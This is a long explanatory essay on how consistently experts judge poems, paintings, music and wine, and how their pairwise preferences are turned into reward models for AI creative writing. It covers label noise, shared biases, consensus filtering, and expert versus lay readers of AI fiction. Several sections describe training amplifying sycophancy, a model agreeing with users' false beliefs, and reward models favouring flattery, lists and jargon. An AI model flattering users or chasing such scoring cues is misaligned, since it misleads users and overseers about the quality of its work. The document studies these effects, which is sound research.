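The literary critic I. A. Richards gave unsigned poems to his audiences at Cambridge and let them take a week to write comments. He printed extracts from these in *Practical Criticism* (1929). Many readers disliked a sonnet by John Donne and a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins, while verses by the army chaplain G. A. Studdert Kennedy were more popular. No other group saw the poems with the names attached, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a famous name affects readers' judgments. Richards also chose which comments to print, and most of his readers were students of English rather than established critics.

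Richards was most troubled by how many of the readers he tested couldn't say in plain prose what a poem meant. This matters for the comparison with wine because a misreading is a demonstrable error. Some of the readers' apparent disagreement in taste came from misreading the poem.

Untrained judges did better in other experiments. In *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art* (2011), Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner showed 72 students pairs of abstract paintings similar in colour and brushwork, one by a recognised artist and the other by a child or an animal such as a chimpanzee or elephant. The students judged the artist's painting the better work about two times in three, and more often than chance even when the researchers had swapped the labels, so they could see some difference in quality despite the false labels. But an error rate of one in three is high when the alternative is by a child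 or an animal, and art students judged the paintings no better than psychology students did.

Psychologists who study creativity often say that experts agree well. They rely on the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. People who know a field rate a set of collages, poems or stories for creativity, working separately and in random order. Nobody gives them a definition, and they compare the products with each other rather than with the masterpieces of the field. Reliabilities above 0.70 are usual. That sounds much better than wine, but the figure describes the average of a whole panel. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives the correlation between two single judges:

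r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

If ten judges have a panel reliability R of 0.80, then r is 0.80 / (10 − 7.2), or 0.29. These judges agree with each other slightly less than wine judges do, and the panel's reliability is high because the panel is large.

The technique has also shown that novices can't always replace experts. James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues (2008) had ten published poets and 106 students rate the same 205 poems, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22. Averaging across so many students should have removed most of their random error, so they probably shared a taste that the poets didn't. A later study by the same researchers found a correlation of 0.71 for short stories. Expertise seems to change judgments of poems much more than judgments of stories, perhaps because far more people read stories than poems.

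### Near ties and clear failures

In all these fields, judges have the most trouble when the candidates are close, as when Booker Prize judges choose a winner from novels they have already shortlisted. Ginsburgh counted the editions of each shortlisted book that appeared 11 to 20 years later. Only three of 14 winners had more editions than every other book on their shortlist. With four to six books on each list, picking winners at random would have produced two to four. Editions are a crude measure of quality, and the judges may have done well in narrowing the year's fiction to a shortlist, but their final choice seems to have added very little.

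Hodgson found that a gold at one wine competition doesn't predict a gold at the next, and there is a similar result for music. *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?* (Asmat, Borowiecki and Law, 2023) studied 370 competitions in which the audience also gave a prize. Jury and audience chose the same musician 38% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance with five or six finalists. Winning the audience prize sometimes predicted winning later competitions, but winning the jury's first prize did not. The comparison is a little unfair to juries, because musicians who have won a major first prize have less reason to keep competing, and those who do may not be typical.

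Judges do better at recognising clear failures, though the evidence for this outside wine is mixed. Mehr and colleagues' listeners could tell a winner from someone eliminated early. Domenic Cicchetti's 1991 review of peer review found that reviewers in broad fields agreed more about what to reject than about what to accept, but the reverse was true in specialised areas of physics. One of Manturzewska's experts gave 22 out of 25 to the performance that the group as a whole liked least.

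Some of the wine judges' difficulties seem specific to wine. Tannin and alcohol build up in the mouth, so each wine physically affects how the next one tastes. The suggestion that experts are easier to mislead than beginners also has little support outside wine. The professional musicians Tsay tested relied on sight about as much as novices did. Among the people Vogt and colleagues tested, experience playing the violin or viola predicted how well they judged from sound but not from video.

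Rereading and giving reasons let people correct some mistakes in judging writing, which gives it a limited advantage over wine. These practices haven't made examiners consistent or reviewers agree. But a teacher can show a student which line of a Hopkins poem the student misread, whereas nobody can show a wine judge which of three scores for the same bottle was right.

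## How expert preferences become a reward for an AI model

Developers who train AI models on expert judgments often keep only a record of which of two stories an expert preferred, even though the expert can usually explain why. They fit a reward model to thousands of these choices and use its scores to train the writing model. The experts usually don't read the stories the writing model produces during training, so nobody corrects the reward model if its scores don't match their taste.

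### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P is the probability that an expert picks story A over story B. The rewards rA and rB are the scores that the reward model gives the two stories, and exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If A leads by 0.4, experts should pick it 60% of the time, and if it leads by 2, 88% of the time. Adding ten points to every story's reward would leave these probabilities the same, because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards. For two options, this formula is the same as the Plackett–Luce model that Bodington applied to the Paris wines.

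Training adjusts the reward model until the formula makes the experts' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the reward model takes a story's text as input, it can score stories that no expert has seen. It relies on whatever features distinguished the chosen stories from the rejected ones, even if the experts chose for other reasons.

### Random answers and shared cues

Suppose B is better than A by 0.4, so that careful experts choose B 60% of the time. If half of their answers are random, perhaps because they are tired, B's share falls to 55% and its fitted lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. B is still ahead, and developers can establish that with about four times as many comparisons, unless every answer is random.

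Reward models seem to tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced varying shares of the training labels with random ones. With a quarter of the labels random, the reward model was right 80.4% of the time on a standard test, and with three quarters random it was still right 72.2% of the time. With all the labels random, it scored 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

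Errors in real data are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in one widely used human preference dataset are unreliable, and notes that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. If experts comparing two stories answer almost at random when the difference is subtle, the reward model will give subtle merits too little weight compared with obvious ones.

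Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct a bias that the experts share. Suppose they answer carefully but all favor neat endings, and A has one. If the neat ending adds 0.8 to A's score, A leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and experts choose the worse story 60% of the time. The margin of error on that figure is about ten percentage points with 100 comparisons and about one with 10,000, so the larger sample only strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about raters who work under the same conditions, and adds that a larger dataset doesn't reliably prevent the problem. It's also impossible to tell from the choices alone whether a neat ending is an irrelevant cue or part of what makes a story good.

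Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such cues in a dataset used to train many leading reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers into pairs that differed mainly in one feature. When that feature was a list, models picked the version with the list 89.5% of the time. The two figures come from different pairs, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much training exaggerated the preference. People also mostly preferred the version with the list in the rewritten pairs.

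Jargon is a clearer case. In the training data, people had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the rewritten pairs. Across all five features tested (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a feature's presence had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Without such cues, reward models may predict people's preferences poorly. When *Beyond Correctness* (2025) matched pairs of texts for length, grammar and factual accuracy, standard reward models picked the text people preferred only 52.7% of the time.

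### Why training finds the cue

Training makes high-scoring stories more likely, and the cue raises a story's score. Developers usually also penalise the writing model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this compromise:

new probability of a story ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

Here r is the story's reward, β is the strength of the training, and ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Suppose the original model writes stories like A, which contain the cue, 10% of the time, and better stories like B the rest of the time. The reward model scores A 0.4 higher than B.

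| Strength of training (β) | Share of stories like A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.7% |

Experts chose A only 60% of the time, but after strong training the model almost always writes A. Random answers do much less harm. In the earlier example, they halved B's lead, which the developers could offset by doubling β.

Shapira and his co-authors studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but their theorem covers any trait. Training makes a trait more common if it is overrepresented among the original model's high-reward outputs. A trait that the original model never shows can't spread this way. The same thing happens without further training if developers have the model write many answers and keep only the one with the highest reward.

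Developers can penalise a cue once they know about it, and length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers, and argues that correcting one bias pushes training towards others. It also cites a study in which two methods for removing the length preference more than doubled the failures on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

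Another approach is to collect the experts' reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert who compared two sets of advertisements and preferred the one that named the product and kept to a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's model o3-mini picked the same set but praised its emoji and layout, while the stronger o3 checked the character count. Both models got full marks for the choice. Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model to match people's reasons as well as their choices, and using it improved another model's score on a standard creative writing test by 7%.

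Experts may not be able to state all their reasons, though. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people's preferences can be predicted from written criteria, compared with a model trained directly on the texts and choices. For humour, creative writing and peer review, the criteria captured only 61% to 85% of what was predictable. The more weight the researchers gave to the criteria, the more of the unstated preference they lost. They ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but don't claim that it must be unspoken expertise. If the gap does reflect such expertise, a reward built from a checklist would miss some of what good editors respond to.

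### How disagreement limits measurement

When experts disagree, even a perfect reward model will sometimes fail to match an expert's choice. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% agreement rate between two of its experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their choices. The study's best scoring method reached 65.7%, which looks good relative to that bound.

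But a model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every pair of reports has a common verdict, and each expert independently matches it with probability a. Two experts agree if both match it or both miss it:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.714

This gives *a* ≈ 0.83, so a model that always gave the common verdict would match a single expert 83% of the time. The study's labels are majority votes, mostly of three experts, and a vote of three would match the common verdict about 92% of the time. On these assumptions, that is the ceiling, and 65.7% is far below it.

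The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that 43% of the pairs are so clear that all experts agree, and the rest are so close that the experts choose at random. Two experts would still agree 71.4% of the time, but no model could do better than that, so the study's upper bound would be correct.

| Topic | Kappa | Value of a | Ceiling if all pairs are equally hard | Ceiling if pairs are either clear or toss-ups |
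|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 0.85 | 94% | 75% |
| All topics | 0.428 | 0.83 | 92% | 71% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 0.79 | 89% | 67% |

The ceiling probably lies between the last two columns. The researchers had removed weak reports and kept the two best for each question, so many pairs may well have been close to toss-ups. Collecting ten votes on each pair would help show whether some pairs were harder than others. If all pairs were equally hard, most would split about eight to two, but a mixture of easy and hard pairs would produce many unanimous votes and many near five to five. The study's figure for unanimous votes doesn't help here, because with three experts and two options it can be calculated from the rate of agreement.

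For questions of taste, the assumption of a common verdict is even more doubtful. If 83% of experts consistently preferred plain reports and 17% consistently preferred detailed ones, the equation would give the same answer, but the minority wouldn't be making mistakes. Experts may also not judge independently. A shared liking for lists would raise *a* without making anyone a better judge, just as the oak course raised Ada and Bruno's agreement without improving their judgment.

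Some researchers avoid the problem by discarding disputed cases. Wang and colleagues had three people judge each of 350 examples of creative writing and kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the writing on which good judges may differ.

### One reward for several tastes

Suppose 55% of experts always prefer spare stories and 45% always prefer ornate ones. The Bradley–Terry formula gives spare stories a reward 0.2 higher. The gap would be the same if every expert slightly preferred spare stories and often wavered, so we can't tell from the fitted reward whether the experts are divided or unsure. If the original model wrote both kinds equally often, training with a β of 20 would make 98% of its stories spare, even though Hume would probably call the experts' difference in taste blameless.

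In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating each of the others.

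Borda count can pick a different winner from averaging scores. In the earlier example of five oak lovers and four people who preferred lean wines, the wine in between averages highest, at 15 out of 20. But the oaked wine beats each of the others by five votes to four, so it has the highest Borda count. A reward model fitted to these tasters' choices would therefore favour the oaked wine, and training would make that small lead much larger.

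A choice records which option won but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even though this helps most users only slightly and harms the few who need the grant. The researchers also show that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, an expert who loves ornate prose might vote against a good compromise story to stop it from beating an ornate one.

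### Typical text and narrower writing

A liking for familiar text is a shared cue that could affect almost any kind of writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested for it in a dataset where people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal ratings for correctness. To measure how typical each answer was, they used the probability that a base model, one without any preference training, gave to its words. They then fitted this equation:

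reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text) + noise

If typicality made no difference, α would be 0, but it was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival. In four other datasets, one of which was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

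Zhang and colleagues suggest several psychological causes, including the mere exposure effect that Cutting tested with paintings. But equally correct answers can differ in quality, and clear, well-organised prose is probably easier to predict, so part of α may reflect real quality. The raters were also judging general helpfulness, and expert readers of fiction might be more tired of familiar phrases than these raters were.

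If the bias is real, it breaks ties between equally good texts. Under the equation, training raises each of these texts' original probability to the power 1 + αβ and rescales the results. Suppose a model has three equally good openings for a story and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With a power of 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. Zhang and colleagues show three stories that a trained model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold.

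Pairwise comparison is badly suited to catching repetition, because an expert who sees two stories at a time may reasonably choose the one about Elara without knowing that the model has written it a hundred times.

Preferences are only one cause of the narrowing, and perhaps not the main one. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on preferences. Zhang and colleagues measured how different a model's poems were from one another at each stage. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss came before preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

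*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of the open model Olmo 3 that went through the same stages of training on different data. One version lost 62% of the base model's variety in fine-tuning, where it imitated just two other AI models, and another 4% in preference training. The other lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23% in preference training. Some of the second version's preference data came from an AI judge, so the study can't show how much of the loss came from human taste.

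Both versions' stories became much less varied after training. The number of distinct stories in sixteen attempts at a prompt fell from the equivalent of 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. If the judge was right, the trained models are better for someone who reads one story, though their stories may bore someone who reads many.

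Model outputs don't always narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are too varied for the task. But it also notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can keep the bias towards typical text, because the preferences themselves are biased.

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges in place of people, which could make the narrowing worse if the judges also prefer predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of small open models. Training made the models' stories more predictable, but it increased their preference for predictable stories as judges by less than one percentage point. The experiment was small, and the increase could have been about five points for the pairs of stories that differed most. Training did make the judges more easily swayed by length and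 by the order in which the stories were presented. When asked which text was more creative, one judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy changes the prompt rather than the reward. They ask a model for five stories with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one story at a time. Much of that gain may come from asking for several stories together. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list, and 3.01 when it added probabilities. The probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on questions with many correct answers, asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for a list, or slightly worse.

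### Separate rewards for separate tastes

Varied prompts can't restore a taste that the reward model has treated as inferior, so developers need to model the raters as well as the texts. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each text instead of one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. It detected the conflict even though the data didn't label which criterion each rater had used. The same method might reveal that experts are divided about ornate prose, but developers would still have to decide how ornate the model's stories should be.

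Developers could instead fit a separate reward to each person. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) did this for readers of creative writing, training a model of each reader's preferences from measured features of the texts. Many of the readers had judged only a few texts, which is likely to be a common problem. If random error outweighs personal preference in judging writing, as it seems to in judging wine, developers would need many answers from each person to tell their taste from their mistakes. Other people's answers would help only where their tastes overlap.

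Fitting a reward to each group of like-minded experts is a compromise, because members of a group can still cancel out one another's errors. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes a weighted sum:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over all groups g of wg / (1 + exp(−(rgA − rgB)))

Here wg is the share of experts in group g, and rgA and rgB are the rewards that the group's members would give the two stories. If developers had one reward for experts who love spare prose and another for those who love ornate prose, a user could choose between two models, or one model could adapt to the user. Developers can't find these groups if they pool the choices without recording which expert made each one.

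*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) personalises models by merging them, and tests the method on story preferences for different kinds of editor. One is a literary editor who values restraint and gives no credit for length. The preferences come from prompts describing these roles rather than from working editors, so the test can show whether a model can match a taste that someone has described, but not whether it could learn a real editor's taste, some of which the editor may be unable to put into words.

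Training a separate reward for each group also doesn't remove the influence of a cue that every group relies on, and the members of some groups may agree because they make the same mistake, not because they share a taste. For example, a model trained on the choices of Diederich's error-counting essay readers might write faultlessly punctuated essays with no substance. Before giving such readers their own reward, a developer would have to decide whether they have a legitimate taste or are overlooking what matters in an essay, and couldn't determine this from their choices alone.

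## What expert judgments of AI writing have shown

*Art or Artifice?* (2024), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, was one of the first careful expert evaluations of AI fiction. The researchers recruited ten experts and assigned three of them to each of 48 stories. The experts judged each story on 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity, such as whether the ending feels earned. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*, and three AI models of the time wrote the other 36. The magazine's stories passed about 85% of the tests, compared with about 30% for the best model.

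Those models are long out of date, so the gap doesn't show how well AI writes now. The experiment also measured agreement among the experts, who agreed much more on some questions than on others. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists kappas from 0.27 to 0.66 for the tests. It also lists a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 for joke writers. Alpha is a similar measure, on which 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

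### How closely expert readers agree

Later studies report anything from almost no agreement to very close agreement. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the closest agreement in *RAVEL*, for which they trained 36 people with backgrounds in writing to score 1,800 AI-written texts from 1 to 5. Most had studied subjects such as literature or journalism, and 23 were still postgraduate students. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators compare a small model's stories from before and after training.

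The readers in other studies had very different qualifications. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used 28 writers, nearly all from American master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and 516 college-educated general readers. Eleven experts labelled WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset behind *Beyond Correctness*, after eight hours of training in which they scored 50 practice texts and discussed their disagreements. *CLIN* (2026) used five raters for short literary texts in Persian, and *Narrative-UFET* (2026) used two raters for each of two sets of AI-written narratives. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) used three unpaid volunteers.

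| Study | Raters | Items | Training or guidance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Art or Artifice?* | 10 experts, three per story | 48 stories | 14 yes-or-no tests | Kappa 0.27 to 0.66 |
| *Beyond Correctness* | 11 experts | 1,800 pairs | Eight hours | Kept a pair only if two of three annotators agreed |
| Feng and colleagues | 36 people with writing backgrounds, two per text | 1,800 texts | Training and a detailed scoring guide | Kappa 0.71, correlation 0.87 |
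| Motwani and colleagues | 3 professional annotators | 500 pairs | Seven criteria | Kappa 0.55 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 28 MFA writers | Pairs of excerpts | Their degrees | Kappa 0.41 and 0.67 for quality |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 516 general readers | Pairs of excerpts | None | Kappa 0.08 and 0.12 for quality |
| *CLIN* | 5 raters | Short Persian texts | A list of questions | 0.49 for creativity, as an average of five |
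| *Narrative-UFET* | 2 raters per set | 100 narratives | Written definitions and a short pilot | Gwet's AC2 of 0.74 and 0.45 for creativity |
| Singh and colleagues | 3 volunteers | 100 stories | A shared rubric | Alpha 0.23 for craft, 0.04 for originality |

Part of the variation comes from the statistics used. The 0.49 for the Persian texts is the reliability of five raters' average score, and the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of only about 0.16 for a single rater. The two raters in *Narrative-UFET* gave nearly everything high marks, so the researchers chose Gwet's AC2, an agreement measure that stays high in such cases.

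The choice of agreement measure can greatly change the result. In an invented example, two readers each pass 95 of 100 stories and fail five, but never fail the same one. They agree on 90 stories, and chance alone would give about 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet's measure estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.89. The higher figure is reasonable for checking whether both readers find most of the stories acceptable, but the lower one is better for someone who wants to know which stories are bad. Measures can also diverge on real data. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of student research proposals, agreement between two instructors' marks for language was 0.85 on a measure that gives credit for near misses and 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha.

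The instructions given to experts matter at least as much. For one task in *RAVEL*, experts scored a model's attempt to supply a missing passage. Their guide set a reference passage at 4 out of 5 and required a score below 3 for anything with a factual error, a pointless repetition or a clash with the surrounding text. People who follow such a guide will agree partly because they are applying the same rules. Before releasing the data, Feng and colleagues also had the five experts who agreed most with the others recheck all the scores. That would remove careless errors, but it would also remove the verdicts of any expert with unusual and better taste, such as Ada before the course in oak.

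Raters also agree less about some qualities than others. The volunteers agreed least about originality, and raters in *Narrative-UFET* agreed less about creativity than about grammar, plot or consistency. The volunteers' average ratings were still useful. On a five-point scale, the volunteers rated stories about half a point higher for structure when the model had received all its instructions at once rather than one by one. Each group had 50 stories, so much of the disagreement about single stories cancelled out.

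### What a consensus filter removes

Many datasets leave out pairs on which raters disagreed. WritingPreferenceBench keeps a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Wang and colleagues were stricter, requiring unanimity, and kept 207 of their 350 examples. If each rater chose one of two texts, that implies any two raters agreed about 73% of the time.

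Keeping only the pairs on which experts agree can make a reward model look much better than it is. Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs one story is clearly better, and each expert picks it 95% of the time. The other 40 pairs are toss-ups. A reward model that always gets the clear pairs right and guesses on the rest will match a single expert 77% of the time. If the developers keep only the pairs on which three experts agree, about 61 remain, and the same reward model matches the experts on 92% of them. About ten of the remaining pairs are still toss-ups on which the experts agreed by chance.

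Filtering also exaggerates the majority's taste. If 55% of experts prefer spare stories and 45% prefer ornate ones, three randomly chosen experts will all agree on about a quarter of the pairs comparing the two. Spare stories will win 65% of the pairs they agree on. A model trained on the filtered data would learn a stronger preference than the experts have, and nobody could recover the real split from the remaining data. Publishing every vote would let other researchers decide whether to filter.

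### Experts and general readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the two kinds of reader most directly. The MFA writers each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and three AI models did the same from identical instructions. In a second round, the researchers trained ChatGPT further on one author's complete works at a time. Both groups of readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. The MFA writers were also the expert readers, but never judged their own excerpts.

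The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one. Because readers always chose between one AI excerpt and one human excerpt, the ratio equals the square of the odds of choosing AI, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. For example, an odds ratio of 1.87 means that readers chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time. The table converts all the results into percentages.

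| Readers and question | AI chosen, instructions only | AI chosen, after training on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| MFA writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

Before the AI's extra training, experts strongly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's. Afterwards, both groups preferred the AI's excerpts, general readers by a wider margin.

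One explanation is that the experts had more delicate taste. An automatic detector recognised 97% of the first set of AI excerpts, and the more machine-like it scored an excerpt, the less the experts liked it. The score made little difference to general readers' preferences. Hume would expect this difference if the experts had read enough good prose to be tired of clichés. But the density of clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between the detector's scores and the experts' choices. The experts may have noticed other faults, or they may have recognised AI prose and marked it down for that reason, which would be closer to prejudice. After the extra training, the detector recognised only 3% of the AI excerpts, so the experts probably couldn't recognise them either.

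The experts' agreement on quality rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 in the second round, when the AI writing was much harder to spot. Their preferences were split fairly evenly between AI and human writing overall, but they largely agreed on which excerpt in a pair was better. Their agreement seems to reflect a shared response to the prose more than a shared opinion of machines.

The human writers were at a disadvantage because they were imitating someone else's voice, while the model had trained on everything that person had published. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI writes better than these writers do in their own voices. It also doesn't show that AI could keep up the quality for a whole novel.

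In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) also used 28 MFA writers, apparently the same ones, so the study isn't independent evidence. The margins were somewhat wider, with experts choosing human writing 82.7% of the time at first and AI writing 62% of the time after the extra training. The study also examined the reasons readers gave. The 131 lay judges mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, and often said an excerpt was easier to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images or sentences. The two groups differed in their standards as well as their skill, and a reader who wants a story to be easy to follow isn't making a mistake.

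Comparisons of expert and lay aesthetic scores for AI-generated images seem to be much rarer. The scores that shaped early image generators came largely from hobbyists. LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, built a widely used aesthetic scorer mainly from ratings by users of a photography contest site and of early image generators. Judging some images also requires knowledge that art critics and lay raters may both lack. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) drew up criteria with the help of people who knew the objects, then had a researcher who hadn't spoken to those people apply the criteria. The researcher took one criterion to forbid any embellishment, which its designers hadn't meant. Agreement was especially low for pictures of a guide cane, which blind people use.

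### When readers know who wrote it

Telling readers that a machine wrote a text lowers their opinion of it. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed non-expert readers poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT. Readers who believed a poem was AI-generated rated it lower on most qualities, whoever had written it. Readers who weren't told who wrote the poems tended to rate ChatGPT's poems higher than the poets'.

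In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (2025), Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin ran a similar experiment with AI judges as well as people. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in dozens of styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. Some of the 556 participants saw no labels, some saw correct ones and some saw the labels swapped. The bias towards the text labelled as human was 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among 13 AI models. In a second experiment, the models favoured human labels regardless of which model had written the text.

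So replacing human raters with AI models wouldn't remove the effect of labels and could more than double it. Developers can avoid the problem by hiding the author, as they usually do when collecting preferences. It's less clear how labels affect experts, because these experiments weren't designed to test experts. They might rely less on a label because they can see more in the text, or they might rely on it more because they have stronger views about machines, just as wine experts have stronger expectations about colour.

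The closest evidence about experts comes from interviews in which Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers in their study that excerpts they had preferred were by AI. Some of the writers questioned the criteria they had used, and some decided that the purpose of writing lay more in the process and intention behind it than in the quality of the result. Walton's argument about categories could justify part of this reaction, since a memoir by something with no life to remember may be a lesser memoir. But learning that AI wrote a sentence gives a writer who praised its rhythm no good reason to think the rhythm is worse.

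### Whether readers repeat their own choices

Few creative-writing datasets include how often raters make the same choice when they see the same pair of texts twice. In *Consistency Is Key*, Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed research on language data and found that researchers in general seldom report this. In their own experiments on four labelling tasks, people contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. That figure may not apply to choosing between stories, which is a different task.

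The omission matters because inconsistency can look like a difference in taste. If experts repeated only 75% of their choices, two experts with identical tastes would also agree 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.5 when the options are equally popular. Error would then explain almost all of the disagreement behind the MFA writers' first kappa of 0.41. If the writers repeated 95% of their choices, most of the disagreement would come from differences in taste.

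Inconsistent judges can't agree closely, so the agreement between judges puts a lower limit on their consistency, as long as their errors are independent. The MFA writers' later kappa of 0.67 and the correlation of 0.87 in *RAVEL* therefore suggest that those readers were fairly consistent, and probably more so than wine judges, whose scores for the same wine correlate at about 0.50. The general readers' kappa was close to zero, which is too low to show how consistent they were. They may have had very different tastes, as Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest, or many may have been answering almost at random.

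A proper replicate test would be cheap, since a file doesn't change between readings and can be reused for free. But people remember stories, and a rater who recognises a pair may repeat the earlier answer just to seem consistent. The second reading would therefore have to come weeks later, preferably with many other stories in between.

Researchers test AI judges for consistency, usually by swapping the order of the two texts. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, one AI judge gave the same verdict on creative quality after the swap in 83% of 30 pairs, but it agreed with a human reader on only 40% of them (kappa 0.08). The sample is small, but the judge was clearly more consistent than it was good at predicting the reader's preferences.

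### How well models learn from experts

A reward model can learn some of what experts like. The best one in *Rewarding Creativity* wrote an analysis of two stories before choosing between them. It chose the same story as professional screenwriters in 68.3% of 500 pairs that it hadn't seen in training. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size did so in 54.1% of pairs, and two general-purpose AI models did so in 60% and 62%.

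Reasoning before judging also seemed to help in *Beyond Correctness*. One reward model that did this matched the annotators on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese pairs. But two others of the same general design scored only between 50% and 63%, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Standard reward models averaged only 52.7%, but that figure is a little uncertain because two of the four have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

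General-purpose models do less well at judging fiction. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several on 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, and most agreed with the annotators 51% to 64% of the time. GPT-5.2 was near the bottom of that range, so literary judgment doesn't seem to come with general ability, although newer models may do better.

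A reward model that matches experts' judgments of existing pairs of texts is useful only if it also leads to better writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu, provides some of the best evidence on whether it does. They trained a reward model on professional writers' edits of AI prose, treating each edited version as better than the original. It reached 74% accuracy on a benchmark drawn from 4,729 judgments of writing quality, on which most leading AI models barely beat guessing. They then had a model revise drafts several times and used the reward model to select a version. Nine experienced writers preferred the selected version 66% of the time, and 72% when its score led by more than one point.

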